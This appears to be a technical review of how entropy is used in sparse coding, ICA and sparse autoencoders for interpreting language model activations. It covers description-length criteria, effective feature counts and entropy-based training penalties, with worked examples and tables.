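In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) started from the same fact about joint and individual entropies. They conjectured that any natural image can be described with only a few parts from a large set, so they looked for one kind of low-entropy code, in which most values are close to zero.

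Olshausen and Field (1996) reduced entropy indirectly, by minimising the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. They got similar results with L1, the log penalty and a third function. They trained 192 directions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Most of the learned directions were small, oriented patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 bits before training to 4.0 after, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the images' variance.

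The drop of 0.6 bits may reflect a fall in joint entropy as well as increased independence, because the code was not a rotation of the image and the reconstruction was not exact. Images with known underlying features provide a better test of whether the method finds them. Olshausen and Field made artificial images out of sparse pixels, stripes or overlapping wave patterns, and the method recovered the parts in all three cases. However, these images had the sparse structure that the method assumes.

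*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) relates sparsity penalties such as L1 to entropy. Up to constants, each penalty equals the negative logarithm of an assumed probability distribution over a latent's values. L1 assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average negative log-probability equals the latent's entropy if the assumed distribution is correct, and is higher otherwise. L1 is therefore an approximate per-latent entropy penalty. The theory in this section supports L1 too, and an explicit entropy estimate would have an advantage only to the extent that the latents' real distributions differ from the one L1 assumes.

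### Choosing a basis by entropy

Another early use of entropy, this time the per-input kind, was in signal compression. In *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection*, Coifman and Wickerhauser (1992) wanted to describe a signal, such as a recorded word, with as few large coefficients as possible. They searched a library of ready-made bases (sets of directions at right angles) for the one that gave the signal the lowest entropy, computed from squared shares.

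A signal with N points has about 2^N bases in this library, far too many to try one at a time. Coifman and Wickerhauser arranged them in a tree, so that each part of the signal can either stay whole or split into two halves. The algorithm starts from the smallest pieces. At each step it compares two neighbouring pieces with a single piece covering both, and keeps whichever has the lower entropy. This works because the entropy of two separate pieces is the sum of their entropies. Computing all the coefficients takes about N log N steps, and the search then takes a number of steps proportional to N.

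The best basis here is the most compact one, which may not match whatever produced the signal. Whether low per-input entropy also reveals features depends on how often they are active. The table below shows three kinds of entropy for features A and B, first with both active 10% of the time and then with both active 90% of the time. Entropies are in bits, and an input with no active latent counts as zero.

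| | Own axes, 10% | Rotated, 10% | Own axes, 90% | Rotated, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of per-latent entropies | 0.938 | 1.618 | 0.938 | 1.618 |
| Average per-input entropy | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Entropy of pooled squares | 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.286 |

Per-latent entropy is lower on the features' own axes whether the features are rare or usually on, but average per-input entropy is lower there only when they are rare. When both features are usually on, most inputs activate two latents on the original axes but only one on the rotated axes. Average per-input entropy is the same on both sets of axes when each feature is on for two thirds of inputs. The ICA argument therefore doesn't justify a per-input entropy penalty, which depends on the features being rare, as L0 does.

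For the last row, we average the squared activations over all inputs before computing the shares. The rotated axes now have the lower entropy at both activity levels. Coifman and Wickerhauser remark that, for a collection of signals, the basis with the lowest entropy is the Karhunen–Loève basis, which is another name for the principal components. In this example, the principal components are the rotated axes. If we first subtract each neuron's average, every rotation has the same entropy. This averaging over inputs discards the information about which latents are active together, and we need that information to separate the features.

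### Correlated features

The first condition for the ICA argument is that the features are independent, but many features in a language model are not. A feature for French text and one for the word "le" will often be active together, as will features for computer code and for closing brackets.

Suppose that A and B are still each active on 10% of inputs but are now active together on 8%, so that each is present 80% of the time when the other is. The total entropy on their own axes is still 0.938 bits, because it depends only on how often each is active, but the total on the rotated axes falls to 0.922 bits. Minimising entropy would now replace A and B with one latent for their sum and another for their difference. If each were present less than about 79% of the time when the other is, the original axes would still have a lower total than the 45-degree ones.

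Whitening makes the problem worse because it forces the outputs of ICA to be uncorrelated. A and B have a correlation of 0.78 in this example, so this version of ICA could not return both, whatever their entropy.

Features that exclude each other are less of a problem if they are rare. If two rare features A and B never occur together, the entropies of the two axes add up to 0.938 bits on the features' own axes and 1.644 bits on the rotated ones, almost the same as for independent features.

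Olshausen suggests building dependence into the assumed distribution when no independent linear code exists, which may be the case for natural images. That would require knowing something in advance about which features depend on each other. Dependence may also be worth finding in its own right. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that the original hypothesis overemphasized compression and saving neurons but correctly drew attention to redundancy.

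### Gaussian features

The second condition is that at most one feature is Gaussian. If two independent Gaussian features have the same variance, their joint distribution looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of axes has the same total entropy. Hyvärinen and Oja note that one Gaussian feature is not a problem, since the other features determine all the remaining directions.

Sparse features are far from Gaussian, so they meet this condition easily. The condition is more likely to fail for the rest of the activation vector. If part of the vector is the sum of many weak contributions, that part will be close to Gaussian in every direction. ICA would still return axes for it, but sampling noise would determine them. It would be a sign of this problem if repeating the analysis on new data changes the axes.

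### More features than neurons

Superposition violates the third condition, that there are no more features than dimensions. Standard ICA has one output per dimension, so for a layer of 512 neurons it can return at most 512 latents. Olshausen explains that adding outputs to the usual algorithm doesn't help, because the extra ones drop out. With three colours in two dimensions, no matrix W can undo the mixing, because different colours give the same vector.

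An SAE can have more latents than the layer has neurons because its encoder isn't linear. If its reconstruction is exact, the activation vector and the code determine each other, so they have the same joint entropy. The sum of the latents' individual entropies therefore still can't fall below the joint entropy of the data. With an SAE, however, very different codes can come close to that minimum.

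Low per-latent entropy hardly distinguishes a code made of independent parts from a lookup table that lists every combination. In the independent version of A and B, an SAE could use three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". A ReLU encoder can compute all three ("both" is ReLU(A + B − 1)), and the reconstruction is perfect. The latents' entropies total 0.954 bits, only 0.016 more than for the two real features. With a million equally likely inputs and one latent for each, the entropies total 21.4 bits, close to the lowest possible value of 19.9.

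If the features are correlated, the lookup table can have lower total entropy than the features themselves. When A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three combination latents have a total entropy of 0.685 bits, compared with 0.938 for A and B. Barlow and colleagues proved in 1989 that enlarging the output of a code can lower its entropy.

### Uniqueness proofs for larger dictionaries

The proofs that a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can be recovered rely on a limit on the number of active latents. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that at most k latents are active for each input. They also assume the "spark condition", that no two different codes with at most k active latents give the same vector. This condition holds whenever every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning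 that no direction in the set is a linear combination of the others.

The three colours meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because red at 1/3 gives the same vector as green and blue at −1/3 each. An SAE with a ReLU would rule out the negative strengths, but the theorem doesn't use that restriction. The condition is easier to meet in higher dimensions. For randomly chosen directions, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k), where m is the number of latents, so large dictionaries can meet the condition in a fairly small layer.

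Under these assumptions, and with enough varied data, Hillar and Sommer prove that any other code that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k active latents must be the original one, up to the order and scale of the latents. When k = 1, every activation vector lies on a line along one of the directions, so any other code has to use the same lines. When k = 2, the vectors that use latents 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that use latents 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes cross along the direction of latent 1, which identifies that direction. Their proof extends this to larger k.

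These assumptions don't involve entropy or independence between latents. Two features can be strongly correlated as long as each also appears often enough without the other. ICA has roughly the opposite requirements, since it needs independence but not sparsity. A bound on per-input entropy also can't replace a bound on L0, because a code with low entropy may still have many weakly active latents.

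The theorem requires an enormous amount of data. One version needs k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k latents. For 512 latents with k = 10, that is about 3 × 10²¹ activation vectors, roughly 400 billion times as many as Bricken and colleagues used. That much data is sufficient but may not be necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that some or all of the directions can be recovered from far fewer combinations, even with noisy data, an overestimated dictionary size or a dictionary that fails the spark condition. The result still requires an upper limit on the dictionary's size.

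A TopK SAE satisfies the limit on active latents by design, while an SAE with an L1 or entropy penalty has no fixed limit. In either case, the proofs apply only if the layer itself represents each input with at most k features and the SAE's reconstruction is accurate to within the noise. The proofs also do not establish whether training will find the unique solution.

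## Can entropy tell how many features a layer holds?

Researchers have used entropy to find the correct number of features in synthetic data, where they knew the number in advance. No one appears to have shown that this works on a language model.

Researchers have to choose an SAE's dictionary size before they train it. If there are too few latents, some features are missing or share a latent with others, and if there are too many, several latents may stand for one feature. Reconstruction error doesn't help much in choosing the size, because a larger dictionary usually fits better whether or not its extra latents mean anything.

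### The simplest factorisation

"Features as The Simplest Factorization", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, proposed that a layer's features are the latents of whichever factorisation A ≈ SD takes the least information to write down. It suggested that this definition might settle both what a feature is and how many there are.

To measure this "total information", they sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and treated the fraction of entries in each bin as a probability p. Each entry contributes its surprise, log₂(1/p) bits, and the total is the sum over all entries of S and D. Sparser codes take fewer bits because most of their entries fall in the bin around zero, but they usually need larger dictionaries, which add more entries to the total.

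The three colours from earlier show how this can produce a minimum. Suppose each input contains one colour, at varying strength, and the colours are equally common. Writing down a number takes 7 bits (ignoring signs), and naming one of m latents takes log₂ m bits. If the dictionary has only red and green, representing blue takes both, because blue is minus their sum. The average L0 is then 4/3, and a code averages 4/3 × (7 + 1), or 10.7 bits. With all three directions, every input uses one latent and takes 7 + 1.6, or 8.6 bits. Extra copies of a direction don't improve the fit, but they increase the number of bits needed to name a latent. All four dictionaries below reconstruct the data perfectly.

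| Dictionary | Bits for 100 codes | Bits for the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 1,067 | 28 | 1,095 |
| All three colours | 858 | 42 | 900 |
| Three colours, one of them twice | 900 | 56 | 956 |
| Three colours, each twice | 958 | 84 | 1,042 |

Anthropic tested the idea on a larger scale. The researchers generated sparse vectors with a known number of factors and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. They then tried to recover the factors with a classic dictionary-learning algorithm (not an SAE), using many dictionary sizes and L1 weights, and plotted each solution's reconstruction error against its total information. Solutions whose dictionary size matched the true number of factors had the best trade-offs between error and information, and their directions matched the true ones best.

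The researchers generated all of these data synthetically, using the same sparse, linear mixing that the method assumes and a definite number of factors. In a real layer, some features may be thousands of times rarer than others, or come in finer and finer versions, and then there may be no bounce at all. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They also write that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

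### Description length

Total information is a form of minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives its shortest complete description. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) had already applied this principle to sparse codes for signals, counting the model's parameters as part of the description.

In the workshop paper *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They imagine sending activation vectors to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits a code for each vector, plus the decoder that turns codes back into vectors. The description length is the total number of bits in this two-part code.

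Compression alone wouldn't make the latents readable. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder might need fewer bits, but its latents could interact so that none means anything without the others. A person would then have to study sets of latents, and m latents have 2^m possible sets, which is far too many. *Interpretability as Compression* therefore also requires independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations. An ordinary SAE decoder meets this requirement because it adds up one direction per active latent.

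If each latent has to make sense separately, the sender should encode each one separately too. The code length is then the sum of the per-latent entropies, which is what Barlow's minimum-entropy codes minimise. The 2023 note instead pools all the entries of S in one histogram, which ignores differences between latents. If one latent is on 19% of the time and another 1%, their separate entropies add up to 0.78 bits, but a pooled histogram gives 0.94 bits, as if both were on 10% of the time.

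When the distributions are unknown, there is a simpler upper bound on the bits per input:

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

B is the number of bits for an activation's strength, and log₂ m is the number needed to name the latent, as in the colour example. Under this bound, doubling the dictionary adds only 1 bit per active latent. For an SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, doubling the width lowers the total number of bits if L0 falls by 3. The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents. Leaving these out would save about 300 of this SAE's 1,405 bits.

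Ayonrinde and colleagues choose an SAE in five steps:

1. Set the largest acceptable error, either in the reconstruction or in the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.
2. Train a set of SAEs that stay within that error.
3. Round the latents' activations more and more coarsely until the error passes the limit, to find out how much precision they need.
4. At that precision, make a histogram for each latent and add up the entropies.
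5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with SAEs of different widths that all had about the same error on test images. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits and used most of their bits to encode the strengths of many active latents. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits, but their descriptions were long because it took many bits to identify each active latent. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, with latents for longer line segments that several digits share.

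So description length can have a minimum on data that nobody designed to produce one. But these SAEs worked on the images themselves, not on a network's activations. Since nobody knows how many features handwritten digits have, the experiment also can't show that the minimum is in the right place. Line segments look like sensible parts, but that is a judgement by eye.

### Whether to count the dictionary

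Anthropic's total information includes the dictionary, but *Interpretability as Compression* leaves it out when there is a lot of data, because the sender transmits it only once. For an SAE with 25,000 latents on GPT-2 activations of 768 dimensions, the dictionary takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. That is 1,344 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, almost as many as the code itself, but only 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

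Leaving it out is harmless, then, if the dictionary has a fixed size. It isn't harmless if the dictionary grows with the data, as a lookup table does. Ayonrinde and colleagues try to show that description length rules out such tables by comparing three ways of sending a GPT-2 activation vector:

| Method | Bits per token, as published | Bits per token, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
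| The 768 raw activations | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible input | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last published figure doesn't follow from the formula. The lookup table has a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so identifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the strength, giving 2,006. The published figure was calculated by multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead, as a co-author confirmed in the comments under the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*. With the corrected figure, the SAE's description is still the shortest, but it is 30% shorter than the lookup table's rather than 90%.

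A bigger problem is that a lookup table for a real dataset needs only one latent per token in the data, not one for each of the roughly 10^602 possible texts. For a billion tokens, identifying the latent takes 30 bits and its strength another 7, so the code uses 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. If we count the dictionary, the table also needs a new 5,376-bit direction for each token, which makes the total longer than the raw activations. Measuring the error on new text would also rule out the table, because it doesn't contain the new vectors. Without at least one of these safeguards, description length has the same weakness as L0.

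*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) leaves the dictionary out of the bit count. It assumes that sender and receiver agree on the SAE in advance, and it counts only the active latents. Widening the dictionary then adds no bits, so the number of bits can't indicate when to stop.

The comparison with raw activations is also biased toward the SAE, as the paper partly acknowledges. The SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the raw activations are exact apart from rounding. A fair comparison would allow both the same error. Encoding a Gaussian variable with a fraction ε of its variance unexplained takes at least ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. With ε = 0.07 this is 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits for 768 dimensions. That is the worst case, since real activations vary more in some directions than in others, although rounding each number separately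 could add as many as about 200 bits. The SAE's 1,405 bits is also an upper bound, so the SAE may well need fewer bits than the raw activations, but these figures don't show that the difference is large.

### Bins, precision and tolerance

The number of features with the lowest description length also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the layer. One is the precision of the activations. Take two SAEs with equal error:

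| | L0 | Latents | Bits at B = 3 | Bits at B = 5 | Bits at B = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow SAE | 100 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Wide SAE | 60 | 1,048,576 | 1,380 | 1,500 | 1,620 |

The narrow SAE has the shorter description when values are rounded to 3 bits, the wide SAE has the shorter one at 7 bits, and they tie at 5. The wide SAE has a thousand times as many latents, yet a small change in rounding changes which SAE has the shorter description. Finer rounding favours the wide SAE because it has fewer active latents, so there are fewer strengths to write down. If the description also includes the dictionary, finer rounding adds bits to every direction, which favours the narrow SAE when there is little data.

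Ayonrinde and colleagues tie the precision to the error. On MNIST, about 5 bits per non-zero activation changed the mean squared error by 0.0001, against a limit of 0.0150. But they use the same precision for all latents. A commenter on the forum version suggested using fewer bits for latents that only need to be on or off, which would lower the description length and might change which SAE ranks best.

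The histogram in the 2023 note has a different weakness. Anthropic set its range by the largest matrix entry in any of the experiments. If one run produced an entry twice as large as any before it, the bins would become twice as wide, and most non-zero entries in every other run would take about 1 bit less to encode. Sharing the bins makes the runs comparable, but the total for one factorisation then depends on which others are in the batch.

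The choice of error limit may matter even more. A feature that is active on 1% of inputs and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those inputs accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance overall. If the limit allows 7% of the variance to go unexplained, an SAE can omit dozens of such features. With a stricter limit, it would need latents for some of them. The number of features in the shortest description therefore depends on the error limit, and would usually rise as the limit falls.

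The ranking of two SAEs might also change with the limit, since one might have the lower error when few bits are available and the other when there are more. In the discussion under *Interpretability as Compression*, one author expected this to happen at a fixed precision, but said they had not tested it rigorously.

### The search for a bounce in language models

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare their minimum on MNIST to Anthropic's bounce, but there seems to be no published test of the bounce on a language model's activations. The closest evidence is discouraging. Five months after the note, Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, published their SAEs for a real MLP layer. They say they began by looking for an information-based metric to tell them whether an SAE was working, but after a long search had yet to find any satisfactory metric. Real layers may still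 have a bounce, but the people who had proposed total information would presumably have used it if it had worked well.

More recent work on dictionary size has measured reconstruction error instead of description length. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that, with 1.28 billion training tokens, doubling the dictionary still raised explained variance by 2 to 3 percentage points, which gives no sign that the layer's features are running out. Description length could still have a minimum, because each doubling also adds 1 bit per active latent to the bound above.

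In the same experiments, larger dictionaries needed more varied data before they stopped improving. The largest, with 128,000 latents, explained 71.1% of the variance after 640 million tokens and 72.0% after 1.28 billion. If researchers trained every size on the same limited dataset, the largest dictionaries would be undertrained and do worse than they should, which alone might make the plot bounce.

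There may also be a true number of features that is far larger than the size of any dictionary so far. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a language model has a set of basic features, or atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. On this view, a small dictionary gives a correct but incomplete list of features. The theory predicts that large SAEs share many of the features in small ones, and they report that this holds for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models (models that turn texts into vectors).

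If they are right, the dictionary with the minimum description length could leave out features that the layer holds but that are too rare to shorten the description. At 7 bits per number, a new direction in 768 dimensions takes 5,376 bits to describe. If including it saves 20 bits each time the feature is active, it shortens the total description once the feature has been active 269 times. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 100 times in a million tokens, which is too few, but about 10,000 times in a hundred million, which is enough. The best dictionary size would therefore grow with the dataset even if the network stayed the same.

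The theory may not hold for small dictionaries. Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with three latents on data made from four concepts. Its directions started close to single concepts but rotated towards mixtures during training, because mixtures gave a lower error. So when the dictionary is too small, the latents may blend several features instead of capturing the most common features on their own.

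Another approach is to grow the dictionary until it stops gaining new entries. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the activation space of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, into regions this way. The method doesn't use entropy, but its count also depends on resolution. In layer 20, growth stopped at 89 regions for chat, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. In layer 12, code gave 42 regions with one calibration setting and 30 with another. These counts are hundreds of times smaller than typical SAE dictionaries, and they depend on the kind of text, the threshold for a new region and the stopping rule.

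### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* avoids the search over sizes by training one SAE and measuring how evenly its latents are used. It adds up each latent's activation over all the inputs and divides by the total for all latents:

pᵢ = Σ |zᵢ| over inputs / Σ |z| over inputs and latents

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the effective number from earlier, computed for a whole dataset instead of a single input. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

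To validate the measure, Bereska and his co-authors trained 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 features into 5 neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They applied their formula to the networks' weights to get reference values, then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations and computed F from those. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94, which shows that an SAE preserves most of the information the formula gets from the weights. But neither value is necessarily the true number of features, because an estimate that was always double the true number would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

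They also tested whether F levels off as the dictionary grows, using a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned a simple logical task. With an L1 weight of 0.1 or 1, F reached a plateau. At 0.01 it kept growing at every dictionary size they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. We would hope to see a plateau if the network has a definite number of features. But whether one appears depends on the chosen L1 weight, and for a language model there is no known feature count to check that choice against.

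The best evidence that F's absolute value can be meaningful comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, both in networks compiled from hand-written programs and in networks trained from scratch. When the researchers compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than F, performance dropped and then collapsed. However, these tasks have little sparsity and apparently no superposition, so they are a poor guide to language models.

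The paper interprets F as a number of neurons based on Shannon's source coding theorem, which is about how many bits a stream of symbols needs. For example, if 100 latents are used equally, F is 100. If we add one latent that accounts for half of all the activation, the entropy becomes ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 200 and F falls to 20, although giving each latent its own neuron would now take 101 neurons. The paper lists as a property of its measure that adding a feature always raises the count, but this is true only if the new feature's share of the activation is small enough.

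*Superposition as Lossy Compression* used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer for the language model Pythia-70M. In the MLP layer with the highest count, about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron. The smaller number would be about 11 per neuron. Both ratios divide by the 512 dimensions of the MLP layer's output, whereas most work on MLP features studies the neurons of the wider hidden layer.

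Bereska and his co-authors recommend using F mainly to compare networks measured with the same SAE settings, because the count rises when an SAE splits one feature into several latents and falls when it merges features. In one comparison, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) lowered F by up to half. They suggest that the network stores each feature redundantly in several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. But F would also fall if the network kept all its features but relied more heavily on a few of them.

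## How is entropy built into a training loss?

Using entropy only to compare trained SAEs requires training many of them. *Interpretability as Compression* lists this as a limitation in its conclusion and suggests adding the entropy to the loss instead, alongside the reconstruction error. Researchers have done this in several ways, which differ mainly in the distribution whose entropy they compute.

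### A target firing rate

The oldest construction, already in use around 2011, sets a target for how active each unit should be on average. The researcher chooses a target ρ, such as 0.05, and measures each unit's mean activation over the data, ρ̂. The penalty for unit j is the relative entropy between the two, also known as the KL divergence:

KL(ρ‖ρ̂_j) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂_j) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j))

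The formula treats both numbers as the probability that a coin lands heads. If a coin lands heads 5% of the time and we compress its flips with a code designed for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, we waste 0.136 bits per flip. This is the penalty for a unit with a mean of 0.2.

| Mean activation | Penalty with a target of 0.05 | Penalty with a target of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 |
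| 0.01 | 0.060 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.074 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.136 bits | 0.322 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.714 bits | 1 bit |

With a positive target ρ, the penalty, unlike L1, also rises when a unit's average activation ρ̂ falls below ρ, which discourages dead units. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, stress the difference between a code in which every unit is occasionally useful and one that is sparse because most units are dead. But they set ρ to zero in their own work to avoid having to choose it. The penalty then becomes −log(1 − ρ̂), which is lowest for a dead unit.

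With a target of zero, the KL penalty is −ln(1 − ρ̂), which is almost equal to ρ̂ for small means and so is close to an L1 penalty. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the KL penalty as a variant of L1. That is fair when the target is zero, but with a positive target, the KL penalty pushes a unit's mean up whenever it is below the target, while L1 pushes it down.

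Arpit and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about the data, that any penalty that increases with the mean activation can lower a unit's average input during training, and so make it active less often. They also trained four kinds of autoencoder, one of which used the zero-target penalty, with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits and small image patches. With sigmoid units, sparsity rose steadily with the penalty's coefficient as long as the weight vectors had a fixed length. They did not test whether the units became easier to interpret.

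Penalizing a unit's mean activation doesn't ensure that the unit is usually off. A unit that outputs 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05 and no penalty, but so does a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input. A unit that is always on could even carry information by varying between 0.03 and 0.07 around the same mean, if its decoder vector is long enough to compensate for the small range.

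The penalty also does not depend on which units are active together. If 1,000 units each fire on 5% of inputs, every input might activate 50 units, or one input in 20 might activate all 1,000 and the others none. The penalty is zero in both cases, although a person trying to interpret an input would much prefer 50 active units to 1,000.

The formula also works only for mean activations between 0 and 1, which suited older autoencoders. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (Charte, Charte and colleagues, 2018) described sigmoid functions as the most common activations in autoencoders and warned that ReLU tended to make autoencoders worse. Sigmoid functions are S-shaped, and the most common one has outputs between 0 and 1. SAEs for language models commonly use ReLU, whose outputs can exceed 1. A latent that is active at strength 20 on 10% of tokens has a mean of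 2, so the formula would require log(1 − 2), which is undefined. Replacing the mean with the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active would fix this, but that fraction is as awkward to train with as L0.

### Entropy within each input

The KL penalty compares a unit's average with a target. To make each individual code more concentrated, we can add per-input entropy to the usual error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λH

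As we saw earlier, H pushes the larger activations up and the smaller ones down without changing the overall scale of the code.

By convention, p log p is zero when p is zero, but a computer evaluates it as zero times minus infinity and returns an error value that can ruin the training run. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every activation, but in a wide dictionary these constants add up. With 100,000 latents and a constant of 0.0001, they total 10. If one latent is active at strength 10, the constants make up half of the total activation, and the effective number of active latents comes out at about 632 instead of 1. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, the effective number is 1.002.

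Leaving exact zeros out of the sum is safer. With a ReLU, this loses nothing because inactive latents receive no gradient anyway. An input with no active latents still needs a separate rule, such as setting H to zero.

The weight λ is harder to choose for entropy than for L1. In the earlier example, two latents at right angles have correct activations of 4 and 2. With L1, the weaker latent fades gradually and reaches zero at λ = 4. With entropy (in natural units), the best solution keeps it at about 1.6 until λ reaches roughly 6.5, then drops it to zero. A small change in λ can therefore remove a latent that was contributing a third of the code.

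The threshold also depends on the size of the input. If we double both activations to 8 and 4, the squared errors quadruple while the entropy stays the same, so the threshold rises to about 26. L1's threshold only doubles. One value of λ can therefore be too strong for short activation vectors and too weak for long ones. Scaling all the vectors to a similar length before training would reduce this problem.

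Another risk is that a few latents come to dominate. H is zero whenever each input activates a single latent, even if every input activates the same one. Only the reconstruction error pushes the SAE to use different latents for different inputs. Since the entropy term strengthens whichever latent is already most active, latents that start with an advantage may become the strongest on many inputs while others never activate.

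### Maximising the entropy of average usage

One way to prevent this is to subtract a second entropy, the usage entropy, from the loss. This is the entropy of the latents' average shares over a batch of inputs, and it is high when all latents are used about equally. Subtracting it therefore rewards keeping latents in use. The table shows three ways of using four latents for four equally common inputs.

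| | Average per-input entropy | Usage entropy | Usage minus per-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input uses latent 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each input uses its own latent | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Every input uses all four equally | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first and second cases both have low per-input entropy, and the second and third both have high usage entropy, so optimising either one alone can't single out the second case. Usage entropy minus per-input entropy is highest in the second case. This difference is the mutual information between the input and a latent drawn at random with probability equal to its share, and it measures how much the latent reveals about the input.

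Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) included the usage term in the loss for *wav2vec 2.0*, a speech model that represents short stretches of sound by entries from a fixed list. The term rewards high entropy in the average usage of the entries, to keep the model from using only a small part of the list.

But features in language are not equally common. Suppose one feature is present on 90% of inputs and another on the remaining 10%. Latents that match these two features have a usage entropy of 0.469 bits. Assigning half of the inputs to each latent would raise it to 1 bit, so a strong usage term would favour splitting the common feature and mixing part of it with the rare one. A lookup table with one latent per input gets the highest possible score.

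The usage term would also interfere with measuring how many features a layer represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses nearly the same entropy to estimate the number of effective features in a layer. If training has already pushed that entropy up, a high estimate may be due more to the loss than to the number of features the layer represents.

### Making per-latent entropy differentiable

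Per-latent entropy, which is used to calculate description length, is hard to train with because it depends on a histogram. Moving an activation from 2.3 to 2.4 usually leaves it in the same bin, so the entropy doesn't change and the gradient is zero.

A soft histogram splits each activation's count between neighbouring bins. An activation of 2.3 could count as 0.7 in the bin at 2 and 0.3 in the bin at 3. If it moves to 2.4, a tenth of a count shifts from the bin at 2 to the bin at 3, and the entropy changes by an amount proportional to log(p₂/p₃), where p₂ and p₃ are the fractions in the two bins. The entropy falls if the bin at 3 is fuller, so training pushes activations towards values that are already common. For a sparse latent, the most common value is zero, so training pushes weak activations towards zero, while strong ones may collect around a few typical strengths.

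This pressure is local, so only the adjacent bins push on an activation of 8, no matter how full the bin at zero is.

Another method replaces the histogram with a learned probability distribution, q, for each latent. The penalty for an activation z is its code length, −log₂ q(z). L1 does the same with a fixed Laplace distribution. Training q along with the SAE brings it closer to the latent's real distribution, so the average penalty approaches the entropy from above. *End-to-end Optimized Image Compression* (Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli, 2017) trained an image compressor with learned distributions, adding random noise during training as a smooth substitute for rounding.

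Both methods need directions of fixed length, as an L1 penalty does. Otherwise, shrinking a latent's activations would reduce the number of bits without improving the explanation.

Li and colleagues describe a related approach in which the encoder returns a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The penalty is the KL divergence from that distribution to a prior (a distribution fixed without looking at the input). Its average over inputs is at least as large as the mutual information between input and code, so it limits how much information the code can carry about the input. If the prior treats the latents as independent, the amount above the mutual information includes the latents' total correlation, which measures dependence between them, so the penalty discourages that too. But a latent that doesn't depend on the input and follows the prior adds nothing to the penalty,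 so after training many latents may carry no information about the input.

*Interpretability as Compression* mentions two ways to get an entropy loss, a Bayesian prior and a straight-through estimator. The estimator rounds each activation when computing the output but uses the slope of a smooth function when computing the gradient.

### The Binary Autoencoder

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoencoder of this second kind. It reduces every latent to a single bit, which is 1 if the latent's input is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A histogram of such a latent has only two bins, so its entropy depends only on p, the fraction of inputs on which the latent is 1. To compute gradients, the method uses the slope of a sigmoid function in place of the step function's slope.

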